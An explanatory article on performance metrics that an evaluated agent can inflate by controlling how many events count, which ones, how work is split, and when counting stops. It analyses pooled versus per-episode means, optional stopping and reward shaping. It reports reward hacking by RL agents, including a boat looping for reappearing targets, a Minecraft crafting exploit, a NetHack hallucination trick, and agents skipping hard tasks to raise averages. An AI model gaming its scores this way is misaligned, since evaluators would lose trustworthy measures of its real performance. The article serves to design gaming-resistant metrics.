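# Metrics whose sample size or weighting the evaluated agent controls

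## How an agent can control the sample it is scored on

A performance score is usually a total or an average over many events. Examples include a driver's crashes per mile, the number of right answers on an exam, and the number of correct steps, successful tool calls or solved problems in a test of an AI system. Often the person or program being tested produces these events, and so influences how many there are, which ones count, how large each one is and when the counting ends. Such an agent can raise its score without doing the task any better, even if it doesn't intend to cheat. A program that learns by trial and error to raise its score will drift towards a more favourable sample if that is easier than improving at the task.

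An event here is one item counted in a score, such as a step, a claim, a test, a question or a mile. The score's denominator is the number of events or their total weight.

### Rewards, policies, episodes and returns

Much of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, or agent, observes the state of its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising machine behaviour, gives the example of a household robot that receives positive rewards for bringing a mug closer to the sink and a negative one for breaking it. The agent chooses its actions using a rule called its policy, which is often a neural network. Training changes the policy so that it collects more reward.

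An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, and its return is the sum of its rewards. Designers often discount later rewards by multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, rewards of 1 at steps 0, 1 and 2 give a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a policy's expected return its value and rank policies by it.

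These definitions don't fix the number of rewards in an episode, and the agent may influence when the episode ends. In the simulated walking tasks that Dharna and colleagues describe, a trial commonly ends as soon as the robot's torso drops below a set height. This rule keeps a fallen robot from accumulating energy penalties by thrashing on the ground, but it also makes the length of the trial depend on how the robot moves.

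### Four ways to turn events into a score

A normalization is the rule that turns a total over events into a score. If there are N episodes, and episode i has n_i events and a success rate p_i, the simplest option is to report the sum, Σ n_i p_i. A per-episode mean computes a ratio within each episode, such as the share of correct steps, and averages these ratios, Σ p_i / N, so every episode has equal weight. A pooled mean divides all successes by all events, Σ n_i p_i / Σ n_i, so an episode with ninety events has ninety times the weight of an episode with one. A fixed-set mean averages over a list of cases that someone other than the agent chose, and gives every missing case a stated value, often zero.

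Researchers use all of these, under different names. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2025) calls the per-episode mean of step scores "macro averaging" and the pooled mean "micro averaging", and finds that macro averaging is more common for agents that operate computers. *SeekJudge* (2026), a reward framework for training such agents, averages the step scores within a run instead of summing them, so that a run does not score higher just for having more steps. In *StreamProfileBench*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026) test how well language models track the changing interests of social-media users, averaging first over each user's steps and then over users. The number of steps there depends on how much the user posts, which the model cannot change, so the choice between the two means only affects how much prolific users count.

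How a metric treats missing answers can matter more than anything else in its formula. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks and found one task whose scoring code dropped unreadable answers from the denominator. Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, both correct, so it scored 100.0% over its readable answers and 0.2% over the full set. On a second benchmark, the code dropped unreadable answers from nine of ten models, and counting those answers as maximally wrong lowered the nine models' scores by a median of 55.9 percentage points. The unreadable answers were accidents of formatting. When the audit standardized the whole procedure, including how it read answers, Gemma-4 scored 70.9% on the first task. The 0.2% score therefore did not measure what the model knew, but it gave no credit for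 questions without a usable answer. A model able to choose which questions to leave unreadable could have produced the 100% score on purpose.

### Count, selection, division and stopping

An agent has control of count when it can change how many events there are. CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, awards points for hitting targets along the course. Researchers trained an agent on those points, and it found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. Instead of finishing the race, it circled there and hit them repeatedly. According to Dharna and colleagues, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. In a StarCraft II combat test, agents rewarded for damaging enemy units learned to let the enemy's shields regenerate so that they could damage them again.

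An agent that controls selection decides which events count toward its score. When New York and Pennsylvania began to publish report cards on cardiac surgery, hospitals and doctors had a reason to avoid the patients most likely to do badly. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2002) found such selection in national data on Medicare patients. It also found better matching of patients to hospitals but, on net, worse health outcomes, particularly for sicker patients. Bypass patients in the two states became less ill relative to those in states without report cards, according to *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients*, an NBER digest of the study. An AI system can select by declining to answer. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026), on an agent that answers business questions from databases, lists six defects in its own scoring code, three of them wrong denominators.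 One of these three calculated the cost per correct answer by dividing by all "successes", including clarifications, abstentions and refusals, which lowered the reported cost for any system that earned its score by declining.

An agent has control of division when it can choose how its work is divided into events. For example, a builder scored on the share of jobs finished on time can book one simple repair as nine jobs. A language model can do something similar when each token (a small fragment of text) counts as an event, because a wordier step produces more events from the same reasoning. *StepOPSD* (2026), a training method for agents, counters this by giving every step the same budget of adjustment, however many tokens it contains. This prevents a model from exploiting wordiness, but the model can still learn to exploit how its work is divided into steps.

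An agent that controls when counting stops can stop while its score is good. A baseball player's batting average is hits divided by times at bat, so a player can protect it by not playing. Ted Williams began the last day of the 1941 season at .3995, which rounds up to .400, and his manager suggested that he sit out the remaining games to preserve the mark. Williams played, made six hits in eight attempts and finished at .406, as Baseball-Reference's *September 28* records. Other players may have stopped to protect their averages. Bill James Online counts 195 players who finished a season at .300 and only 107 who finished at .299. *Do Motivated Players Have Higher Batting Averages?* found no statistically significant rise in performance around .300 and attributed an earlier report of one to sampling bias. Stopping can produce extra .300 finishes even if nobody hits better, because a hitter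 at .300 has a reason to stop and a hitter at .299 has a reason to bat again. Even someone tossing a fair coin can expect a record with more than half heads if they can choose when to stop.

One organisation can hold several of these powers at once. In the 1980s the United States gave more than 620 local centres the job of running a federal job-training programme, with wide discretion over whom to admit. It judged the centres partly by the share of enrollees who were employed on the day they officially left. Because an enrollee's employment status could change from week to week, a centre's score depended on the choice of that day as well as on whom it admitted. The Department of Labor partly corrected for selection by adjusting each centre's standard for the people it served. Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, describe a cycle in which managers learned to game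 each measure and the department then rewrote it. Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, found that strategic reporting of outcomes harmed the organisation's true goal.

### A worked example with easy and hard tasks

Suppose an agent receives equal numbers of easy and hard tasks. It succeeds at 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, so its fixed-set mean is 60%. It then starts logging each easy task as nine events that pass or fail together. The agent is no more skilled than before, but nine of every ten logged events now come from easy tasks, so its pooled mean rises to (9 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.3) / 10 = 84%.

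The table below adds two variants. In one, the agent runs every easy task nine times, with the same 90% chance each time. In the other, it declines all the hard tasks. Each run is one episode. The sum is the expected total for one easy and one hard task. The fixed-set mean counts only first attempts and gives a declined task zero.

| What the agent does | Sum | Per-episode mean | Pooled mean | Fixed-set mean |
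|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs each task as one event | 1.2 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Splits each easy task into nine pieces | 8.4 | 60% | 84% | 60% |
| Runs each easy task nine times | 8.4 | 84% | 84% | 60% |
| Declines every hard task | 0.9 | 90% | 90% | 45% |

Splitting multiplies the sum by seven but does not change the per-episode mean, because a task in nine pieces is still one episode. That protection depends on where the episodes begin and end. If each episode contained one easy and one hard task, splitting would raise the ratio within it to 84%, and averaging over episodes would not lower it. Repetition inflates the per-episode mean because the agent now starts the episodes itself. Declining hard tasks raises both means to 90%, because an episode without events has no ratio to include in the average. The sum falls in that row only because failures are not penalized. If each failure subtracted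 a point, a hard task would be worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, and skipping it would raise the sum.

If the agent splits each easy task into k pieces, the pooled mean is (0.9k + 0.3) / (k + 1), which approaches but never reaches 90%, the agent's success rate on the tasks it does best. In general, the pooled mean equals the per-episode mean plus Cov(n, p) / n̄, where n is the number of events in an episode, p is the episode's success rate, Cov(n, p) is the covariance of the two, and n̄ is the average number of events per episode. The two means are therefore equal when longer episodes tend to go no better or worse than shorter ones. After the split, the covariance is 1.2 and n̄ is 5, so pooling raises the mean from 0.60 to 0.84.

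Medical statisticians see the same gap in trials that assign whole hospitals or schools to a treatment. The *CRT-Estimands Framework* distinguishes an average that weights every individual equally from one that weights every cluster (here, a hospital or school) equally. *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials* explains that whether the two averages differ depends on "informative cluster size", an association between a cluster's size and its outcomes. In a trial, this association may simply reflect differences between large and small hospitals, but an agent creates it by splitting its easy work.

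### Correct grades and a misleading total

In the worked example, every piece was graded correctly, and success was the right thing to grade. Control of the sample is therefore a separate problem from incorrect grading and from grading the wrong thing.

An agent can raise its score by making the environment record a single event that did not happen. Dharna and colleagues describe a Minecraft agent that clicked on an item in the recipe book and closed the inventory at the right moment. The item appeared without being crafted, and the reward function counted it as crafted. In the dungeon game NetHack, an agent that had to reach a character called the Oracle ate a monster that causes hallucinations, then waited until another monster looked like the Oracle. The environment recorded a success. Detecting these events more accurately would fix both cases, but changing the metric's denominator would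 not.

The other is a score that measures the wrong quality of each event. A chatbot that learns to please may tailor its answers to what users already believe. Even if the record of their approval is accurate and drawn from a fixed list of questions, it measures approval instead of truth. CoastRunners is at least partly a problem of count, even though hitting targets was never the purpose of the race. If each target could have been hit only once, hits would have been a fair sign of progress along the course. Because the targets reappeared, the number of hits no longer tracked that progress.

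*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) distinguishes reward gaming, in which the agent exploits a misspecified reward, from reward tampering, in which it interferes with the process that computes the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) excludes gaming from its scope. An agent that splits or selects its events is gaming the reward, since it leaves the scoring code untouched. Skalse and colleagues consider the boundary somewhat imprecise, because a reward function could in principle forbid tampering if the environment's state captured the effects of tampering.

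### The test for a resistant normalization

A normalization resists a kind of control if the agent cannot use that control to raise its score without performing better on the assigned work. The pooled mean does not resist division, because splitting raised it from 60% to 84% with the work unchanged.

This is stricter than the best-known formal definition. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy reward and a true reward "hackable" if there are two policies where the proxy is higher for one and the true reward is strictly higher for the other. A tie in the true reward does not count, so the splitting agent and an otherwise identical agent that logs its tasks whole would not by themselves show hackability. Ties still matter when a score is used to compare agents. A better agent, with success rates of 95% and 50%, has a pooled mean of 72.5% if it logs its tasks whole, which ranks it below the splitting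 agent at 84%.

In another respect the test is less demanding, because it considers one kind of control at a time. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy can be hacked unless it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is constant. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that such a condition is too restrictive to be useful. The condition becomes attainable when fewer policies are compared, and Skalse and colleagues showed that non-trivial unhackable pairs of rewards exist for any finite set of policies. The test of whether a formula resists splitting compares policies that differ only in how they split.

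Even the fixed-set mean can fail the test for selection if the value assigned to missing cases is too high. If the agent in the example received half credit for each declined task, it would score (0.9 + 0.5) / 2 = 70% by declining all the hard ones, ten percentage points more than by attempting them. This agent scores higher by declining the hard tasks whenever that credit is above 30%.

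## What stopping at will is worth to an agent with no skill

A coin-tossing game isolates the value of choosing when to stop. The player tosses a fair coin, stops at any point and receives the proportion of heads so far. Each toss has a 1/2 chance of heads whatever the player does, so any expected payoff above 1/2 comes from the choice of when to stop. According to *Exact Solution to the Chow-Robbins Game for Almost All n* (Elton, 2023), Leo Breiman seems to have first posed the problem in 1964, in connection with tests of extrasensory perception. Yuan-Shih Chow and Herbert Robbins analysed it in 1965, and it is now called the Chow-Robbins game.

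### Stopping when heads first lead

One simple rule is to stop as soon as heads outnumber tails. Half the time the first toss is a head and the player stops with a score of 1. Otherwise the player keeps tossing until heads lead, which eventually happens with probability 1, and stops with 2/3, 3/5, 4/7 or some other fraction above 1/2. The expected score therefore exceeds 3/4. Propp (2026) proves in *Estimating π with a Coin* that it is exactly π/4, about 0.785.

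The proof works by counting sequences of tosses. Heads first take the lead on toss 2k + 1 if the first 2k tosses contain k heads and k tails, with heads never ahead, and the next toss is a head. The number of such sequences is the Catalan number C_k = (2k)! / (k!(k + 1)!), and each has probability 1/2^(2k+1). The player stops after 1, 3, 5 and 7 tosses with probabilities 1/2, 1/8, 1/16 and 5/128, respectively. Multiplying each probability by the fraction of heads, (k + 1)/(2k + 1), and summing over all k gives half the power series for arcsin(1), which is π/4. Matt Parker tried the rule on 10,000 coin flips recorded years earlier and got an estimate of 3.2266 for π, equivalent to an average score of 0.807.

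*Win Rates at First-Passage Times for Biased Simple Random Walks* (Bruss and Paindaveine, 2025) studies the same rule as a model of reporting bias, in which someone publishes a success rate as soon as it meets a target. A player who stops with a lead of d after N tosses has (N + d)/2 heads, so the proportion of heads is 1/2 + d/(2N). The excess over 1/2 is large only when N is small. Waiting for a bigger lead raises d, but it lengthens the game enough to more than cancel the gain. The expected proportion falls to ln 2, or 0.693, for a lead of two and to 0.644 for a lead of three. For a lead of eight it is 0.561, according to a table in Bayesian Spectacles' *A Transcendental Dance*.

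Optimal play is only slightly better than stopping at the first lead. *On the S_n/n-Problem* (Christensen and Fischer, 2019) places the value of the game between 0.7929535064082 and 0.7929535064091. The simple rule therefore achieves about 97% of the maximum gain available to an unskilled player.

Some players only need to reach a pass mark and do not care about their average. In *An Experimental Mathematics Perspective on the Old, and Still Open, Question*, Medina and Zeilberger (2009) calculated the chances of a player who may toss a fair coin up to 200 times and stops on reaching a target. The player has a 77.5% chance of reaching 60% heads and a 60.8% chance of reaching 70%. If the player must toss exactly 200 times, the chance of finishing with 60% heads or more is about 0.3%.

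### The square-root boundary and the case of five heads and three tails

After n tosses, heads is typically ahead or behind by roughly √n. The lead at which an optimal player stops grows at the same rate. Larry Shepp showed in 1969 that this lead is about 0.84√n for large n, which corresponds to a proportion of heads of about 1/2 + 0.42/√n. This limit does not determine whether to stop in a particular position. Elton gives an exact rule for all n except a vanishingly small share, in which the player stops when the lead reaches 0.83992√n − 1/2 + 0.215/n^(1/4), rounded up. For 100 tosses this is 7.97, so the player stops with a lead of eight, at 54 heads and 46 tails.

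Early positions took decades to settle because proving "stop" is much harder than proving "go". Proving that a player should go on requires only one way of continuing that is worth more than stopping. Medina and Zeilberger found one for two heads and one tail, a position that an earlier article had listed as a stop. Stopping there is worth 2/3, while continuing is worth more than 0.6693, although only if the game can last at least 51 tosses. Proving that a player should stop requires an upper limit on the value of every possible continuation. With five heads and three tails, stopping is worth 0.625. Medina and Zeilberger knew that continuing was worth more than 0.6235 but could not rule out that it exceeded 0.625.

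Häggström and Wästlund (2012), in *Rigorous computer analysis of the Chow-Robbins game*, found a usable upper limit on the expected payoff by imagining a clairvoyant player, who foresees all future tosses and stops at the highest proportion of heads. No ordinary player can do better. From a position with a heads in n tosses, the clairvoyant's expected payoff is at most the larger of a/n and 1/2, plus ¼√(π/n). A second bound is tighter when the numbers of heads and tails are far apart. They then worked backwards by computer from positions up to ten million tosses into the game and proved that stopping at five heads and three tails is optimal. They also determined whether to stop or continue in all but seven of the positions within the first 1,000 tosses.

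Christensen and Fischer showed that the player should stop in all seven of those positions, and they settled every other position up to 100,000 tosses. Their upper limit on a position's value comes from a version of the game played with Brownian motion, the continuous counterpart of a series of coin tosses. That version is slightly more favourable to the player and has a known solution. The limit shows, for example, that the player should stop at five heads and three tails. One more toss leads either to 6–3, where the player should stop with 2/3, or to 5–4, which is worth at most 0.5821. The average of the two is at most 0.6244, less than the 0.625 the player gets by stopping at 5–3.

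The clairvoyant bound also limits how much a player can gain by stopping at will when an evaluator requires a minimum number of events. At toss n, the larger of the current proportion and 1/2 averages about 1/2 + 0.20/√n, and the bound adds 0.44/√n. A player who must toss at least 100 times can therefore expect at most about 0.564, and one who must toss at least 10,000 times can expect at most about 0.506.

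### A mean of ratios and a ratio of means

A game of at most two coin tosses can be written out in full. The player stops if the first toss is a head and otherwise tosses once more.

| Tosses | Probability | Heads | Number of tosses | Proportion of heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tail, head | 1/4 | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Tail, tail | 1/4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Expected value | | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.625 |

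The expected proportion of heads in a game is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.625, but expected heads divided by expected tosses is 0.75/1.5 = 0.5. If each game is an episode, the per-episode mean approaches 0.625 over many games because it averages the proportions from each game. The pooled mean divides total heads by total tosses, so it approaches 0.5. It is lower because the lucky games are short and therefore count for less.

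The same arithmetic explains an old puzzle about family size. In *Brain Teaser*, Landsburg (2010) asks for the expected share of girls in a country where every couple has children until their first boy and then stops. Each family has one boy and, on average, one girl, so a large country has about as many girls as boys. But the share of girls within each family averages 1 − ln 2, or about 31%, because half the families have one boy and no girls. The Big Questions' *Slippery Lube* (2010) also gives about 30% for a single family. Landsburg concludes that two quantities can have an expected difference of zero without having an expected ratio of one.

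Couples cannot shift the overall balance of boys and girls by changing their rule for when to stop having children. *Mathematics of Family Planning in Talmud* (2024) proves this for every rule of the form "continue until there are at least n boys and k girls". If each birth is a boy with probability p, the average number of boys divided by the average number of girls is always p/(1 − p).

### Wald's identity and the optional stopping theorem

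The general reason is an identity due to the mathematician Abraham Wald. Suppose that every event succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and that the agent stops after N events. Let X_i be 1 if event i succeeds and 0 if it fails. The agent decides whether to produce event i before seeing X_i, so that decision can depend only on earlier results and is independent of X_i. Event i therefore adds p × P(N ≥ i) to the expected number of successes. Summing over all i gives

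E[successes] = p × Σ P(N ≥ i) = p × E[N].

If E[N] is finite, expected successes divided by expected events equals p, however cleverly the agent stops.

The optional stopping theorem puts this in a wider setting. A martingale is a running quantity whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its current value. A gambler's fortune in a fair game is the standard example. The theorem says that a martingale has the same expected value at the moment of stopping as at the start, provided that one of three conditions holds:

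- the number of steps has a fixed upper limit;
- the expected number of steps is finite, and the expected size of each step, given the past, stays below a fixed limit;
- the martingale itself stays within fixed limits until the player stops.

The number of successes minus p times the number of events is a martingale that starts at zero. When E[N] is finite, the optional stopping theorem gives Wald's identity again. It also implies that if a metric subtracted exactly p for each event, an agent could not raise its expected score by choosing when to stop. Bruss and Paindaveine point out that such theorems do not directly cover a ratio such as successes divided by N. The expected value of a ratio depends on how its two parts vary together, and an agent that stops while ahead keeps N small when its luck is good.

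The rule "stop when heads first lead" meets none of the three conditions. It sets no limit on the number of tosses, the expected number of tosses is infinite, and the player can fall arbitrarily far behind before recovering. Under this rule, heads minus tails always ends at +1, although its expected change on each toss is zero. Given unlimited time, an agent that earned a point for each success and lost one for each failure could use the rule to guarantee a net gain.

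A cap on the number of tosses removes the expected profit. With at most three tosses, the player finishes one ahead with probability 5/8. In the remaining 3/8 of games the player is behind by 5/3 on average, so the expected profit is 5/8 × 1 − 3/8 × 5/3 = 0. The cap does not correct the proportion of heads in the same way, because a proportion cannot fall below zero, however long the losing run.

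If an agent tosses a fair coin until heads lead by one, the expected numbers of heads and tosses are both infinite, so their ratio is undefined. The pooled mean of a finite number of runs still exists. Playing d runs in a row is the same as playing a single run until heads lead by d, so the expected pooled mean is 0.785 for one run, 0.693 for two and 0.561 for eight, and it approaches 1/2 as the number of runs grows. The expected per-episode mean is 0.785 for any number of runs.

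Even where Wald's identity holds, pooling offers little protection until there are many episodes. In the two-toss game, the expected pooled mean is 0.625 for one episode and 0.5625 for two, and the excess over 0.5 is roughly inversely proportional to the number of episodes. If the agent can decide when the entire record ends, the record is a single episode, and pooling its events changes nothing.

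A loaded coin shows what stopping does for an agent with some skill. When heads has probability 3/4, it takes an average of two tosses for heads to first take the lead, and an average of 1.5 of them are heads, so the ratio of means is 75%. The expected proportion of heads is higher, at √3 × arctan(1/√3), or 90.7%, by Bruss and Paindaveine's formula. For a given lead, this proportion rises with the probability of heads, so agents that all follow the rule are still ranked by skill on average. If only some of them follow it, a less skilled agent can rank higher, as when a fair coin stopped by this rule averages 78.5% and beats a 75% coin tossed a fixed number of times. *Estimating Many Constants With a Coin* (Ekhad and Zeilberger, 2026) gives recurrences for computing such averages quickly at larger leads and reports close agreement with simulations.

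Wald's argument also requires that the agent cannot discard an event after seeing it. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits*, call the opposite case "rewinding": an analyst looks back over the data and reports them as they stood at some earlier moment. Suppose that a player always tosses a fair coin twice, then reports both tosses if the second is heads but only the first if the second is tails. The four equally likely outcomes together give four heads in six reported tosses, so the pooled mean is 67% although the coin is fair. Data-analysis agents do the same thing when they report results selectively.

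### Events with unequal success rates

Wald's identity protects the pooled mean only when every event has the same chance of success. If there are several kinds of event, the identity applies to each kind separately, as Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, prove for data collection of a very general sort. Let kind k succeed with probability μ_k and let N_k be the number of events of that kind. Expected successes divided by expected events is then

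Σ μ_k E[N_k] / Σ E[N_k].

This is a weighted average of the true success rates, and the agent chooses the weights. The agent can raise the average by producing more events of the easiest kind, as the agent that split its easy tasks did.

Stopping alone can raise an agent's pooled mean when difficulty changes during an episode. Suppose the first event in every episode succeeds 90% of the time and the second 30% of the time. An agent that always completes both has a pooled mean of 60%, and an agent that always quits after the first has 90%. The quitter doesn't have to look at any results, only to know that the second event is harder. Its advantage does not come from chance, so pooling more episodes does not reduce it.

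### Which way the bias runs

Stopping early on success raises an average, but other stopping rules can lower it. In a reversed version of the two-toss game, the player tosses again after a head and stops after a tail. The outcomes are a single tail with probability 1/2, head–head with probability 1/4 and head–tail with probability 1/4. The expected proportion of heads is 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.375, which is as far below 1/2 as the original game's was above it. It is lower because the player cannot make up for a first tail but must follow a first head with a toss that may be a tail.

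Shin and colleagues work out the direction of the bias for multi-armed bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, each with its own unknown average reward. They identify three ways in which the data can influence the average that someone later reports for an arm:

- Sampling is optimistic if a higher reward from an arm makes the agent draw from it more often. This biases the arm's average downwards.
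- Stopping is optimistic if a higher reward makes the experiment end sooner, which biases the average upwards.
- Choosing is optimistic if a higher reward makes the analyst more likely to report that arm. This also biases the average upwards.

Each of these results holds when the other two decisions do not depend on the rewards. For a fixed arm, the bias equals −Cov(m, n)/E[n], where n is the number of draws from the arm and m is their average. This is again the gap between per-episode and pooled means. An arm's average is biased upward when higher averages tend to come with smaller samples.

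Their first example has two arms that pay 1 with probabilities μ₁ and μ₂ and otherwise pay 0. The agent draws from them in strict alternation and stops the first time that arm 1 pays. Since the order of draws is fixed, neither average would have any bias at a fixed time. At the moment of stopping, however, arm 1 has paid exactly once in N₁ draws, so its average is 1/N₁. The probability that N₁ = n is μ₁(1 − μ₁)^(n−1). Dividing each of these probabilities by n and adding them up gives

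E[1/N₁] = μ₁ log(1/μ₁) / (1 − μ₁),

where log is the natural logarithm. This exceeds μ₁ for every μ₁ between 0 and 1. An arm that pays 10% of the time has an expected recorded average of 25.6%. For a true rate of 50% the figure is 69.3%, and for 90% it is 94.8%. With μ₁ = 1/2 the example reproduces the family puzzle, with 69% boys and 31% girls in the average family.

An agent with no skill can inflate its score without controlling when to stop, by choosing which result to report. If it draws once from each of ten arms whose rewards are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and reports the largest reward, the reported value averages about 1.54. With K arms, the excess over the true mean grows roughly as √(2 log K).

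Simulations by Shin and colleagues match the predicted signs. They ran two standard bandit algorithms, UCB and Thompson sampling, on three arms with true means of 1, 2 and 3, stopping after 200 draws and repeating each experiment 10,000 times. Both algorithms favour arms that have given high rewards, and all three arms' averages were too low. In another experiment, the agent alternated between two arms and stopped early if arm 1 was far enough ahead, which made arm 1's average too high and arm 2's too low.

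Nie and colleagues (2018) argued that adaptively collected data have a negative bias. Shin and colleagues consider this misleading for practitioners, because the result applies only when the arm and the stopping time are fixed in advance. Real experiments often combine adaptive sampling with adaptive stopping and an adaptive choice of arm, and the net bias can then go either way. For lil'UCB, an algorithm that searches for the best arm, they prove that the net bias is always positive. The algorithm samples promising arms more often, stops when one arm has received far more draws than the rest, and reports that arm. Once deployed, the reported arm will therefore earn less on average than its record suggests.

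In a companion paper on the size of these errors, Shin and colleagues find that the reported arm's average converges to the true mean if the number of draws from that arm grows without limit, even when sampling, stopping, choosing and rewinding all depend on the data. It is not enough for the expected number of draws to grow without limit. In one of their examples, an agent abandons an arm for good after an extreme first reward and otherwise keeps drawing from it. The expected number of draws keeps growing, but in a fixed share of experiments the arm's average stays at that single extreme reward.

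## How totals, averages and fixed charges rank short and long episodes

When an agent has some skill, the length of an episode can depend on its plan as well as on luck. For example, a cleaning robot can stop after the easy rooms or carry on to the hard ones. Which choice scores better depends on whether the designer adds up the rewards, averages them per step, or subtracts a fixed charge for each step.

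### Adding a constant to every reward

Suppose a quick policy collects a total reward of 4 in two steps, and a thorough one collects 6 in ten steps. The designer then adds the same constant to every step's reward.

| Constant per step | Quick policy, ends after 2 steps | Quick policy, waits until step 10 | Thorough policy, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 6 | 14 | 16 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| −0.25 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
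| −1 | 2 | −6 | −4 |

If the quick policy must wait through the other eight steps, earning only the constant, both totals change by ten times the constant and the thorough policy stays two points ahead. If the quick policy can end the episode, its total changes by only twice the constant, so it scores higher under any charge above 0.25 per step. In general, the ranking of two policies with expected returns G₁ and G₂ and expected lengths L₁ and L₂ reverses when the constant crosses (G₁ − G₂)/(L₂ − L₁).

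Even with discounting, a fixed charge per step penalizes long episodes more than short ones. With γ = 0.9, a charge of 1 per step totals 1.9 over a two-step episode and about 6.5 over a ten-step episode. If no policy can end the episode, the total is 10 for every policy.

The average reward per step is 2 for the quick policy and 0.6 for the thorough one. Adding a constant to every step's reward raises both averages by the same amount, so it cannot change their order. However, the average ranks the quick policy first even though that policy collects less total reward.

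### Universal agents that seek or avoid their own end

The sign of the rewards can determine whether an agent acts to end an episode. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved this in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* for a family of idealized agents related to AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that can learn any computable environment. AIXI is not computable, so nobody can build it exactly.

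AIXI's probabilities for its next observation can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of the probability that it is about to die, after which it will observe nothing and take no actions. They prove that the agent values death the same as a permanent state with zero reward. Nobody has to choose that zero, because the agent values an action by adding up future rewards, each weighted by its probability, and after death there are no rewards to add.

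The main results concern a version of the agent that already knows its environment. If rewards are never negative and some available action has positive value, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain, immediate death. If all rewards are negative, the agent takes a certainly and immediately fatal action whenever one is available. Death is the worst possible outcome when rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best when they lie between −1 and 0.

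For example, suppose staying alive gives an agent a reward of 0.3 per step forever and death is worth 0, so the agent stays alive. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, staying alive gives −0.7 per step, but death is still worth 0 because it was never in the list of rewards. The agent now prefers to die. The designer can restore the original preference by adding an explicit death state to the environment and lowering its reward to −1 as well.

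In ordinary episodic tasks, the value after an episode ends is likewise fixed at zero. *Optimal Nudging* (Uribe Muriel, Lozano and Anderson, 2015) defines the end of an episode as a state that leads only to itself and gives no reward. An agent will therefore try to end an episode if it expects the remaining rewards to total less than zero, and to prolong it if it expects them to total more, as the CoastRunners boat did by circling its lagoon.

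A learning agent has a further problem, because its own death never appears in its data. Each time AIXI survives a risk, it shifts some belief from the true, risky environment to an otherwise similar one in which death is impossible. Martin and colleagues prove that its estimate of the chance of dying on the path it follows tends to zero, whatever the true chance. It may still believe that other paths are fatal, such as jumping off a cliff it has never gone near, because it has no evidence that they are safe.

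Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest negative rewards as a safety device, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would pose its own risks and that giving it a reasonably safe way to self-destruct would be difficult. They also warn that computable agents may behave differently from the ones in their theorems.

### Bonuses that cancel along a path

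Designers often add bonuses for progress so that an agent does not have to find a distant goal by chance. This practice, known as reward shaping, can reward the agent for prolonging the episode. If an agent earns a point for each step towards the goal and loses nothing for a step away, it can earn a point every two steps by stepping back and forth. One agent being trained to ride a bicycle to a goal rode in a loop for this reason.

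Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this kind to bonuses that are not differences of a potential. A potential is a function Φ that assigns a number to each state, such as minus the distance to the goal. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is then

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

in the notation of the lecture notes *Inverse RL*.

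Over an episode with states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))].

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second −γΦ(s₁), so the two terms cancel. The terms for every other intermediate state cancel in the same way, which leaves γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The agent cannot change the starting state, so the bonuses can affect its choice of policy only through the last state and when the agent reaches it.

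The designer can remove that influence by setting Φ to zero in every state where an episode can end. The total bonus is then −Φ(s₀) for every path. Any other value shared by all final states would also work without discounting, but with discounting the value must be zero, because γ^T times any other number depends on the episode's length T.

Suppose the agent starts three squares from the goal, Φ is minus the distance and there is no discounting. A direct route earns three bonuses of +1. A route with one step back earns four bonuses of +1 and one of −1, so the total is also 3. If the agent can quit at the start, the rule about final states gives it a bonus of 0 − (−3) = 3 for quitting. Finishing the task earns the same total bonus, so whether quitting is better still depends on the original reward.

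Comparing rewards one step at a time can be misleading when there is discounting. With γ = 0.9, the agent in this example earns a bonus of 0.3 for each step it stands still at the start. Standing still forever earns a discounted total of 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3, the same as walking straight to the goal, which earns 1.2 + 0.99 + 0.81 = 3.

Potentials also explain why adding a constant to the reward is harmless in some tasks but not in others. If Φ is −10 in every state and γ is 0.9, the bonus at each step is 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1. A constant bonus of 1 is therefore potential-based as long as the episode never ends. If it can end, Φ must be zero in the final state, so the bonus on the last step must be 10 instead of 1. That 10 equals the discounted value of receiving 1 per step forever, so the agent loses nothing by ending the episode.

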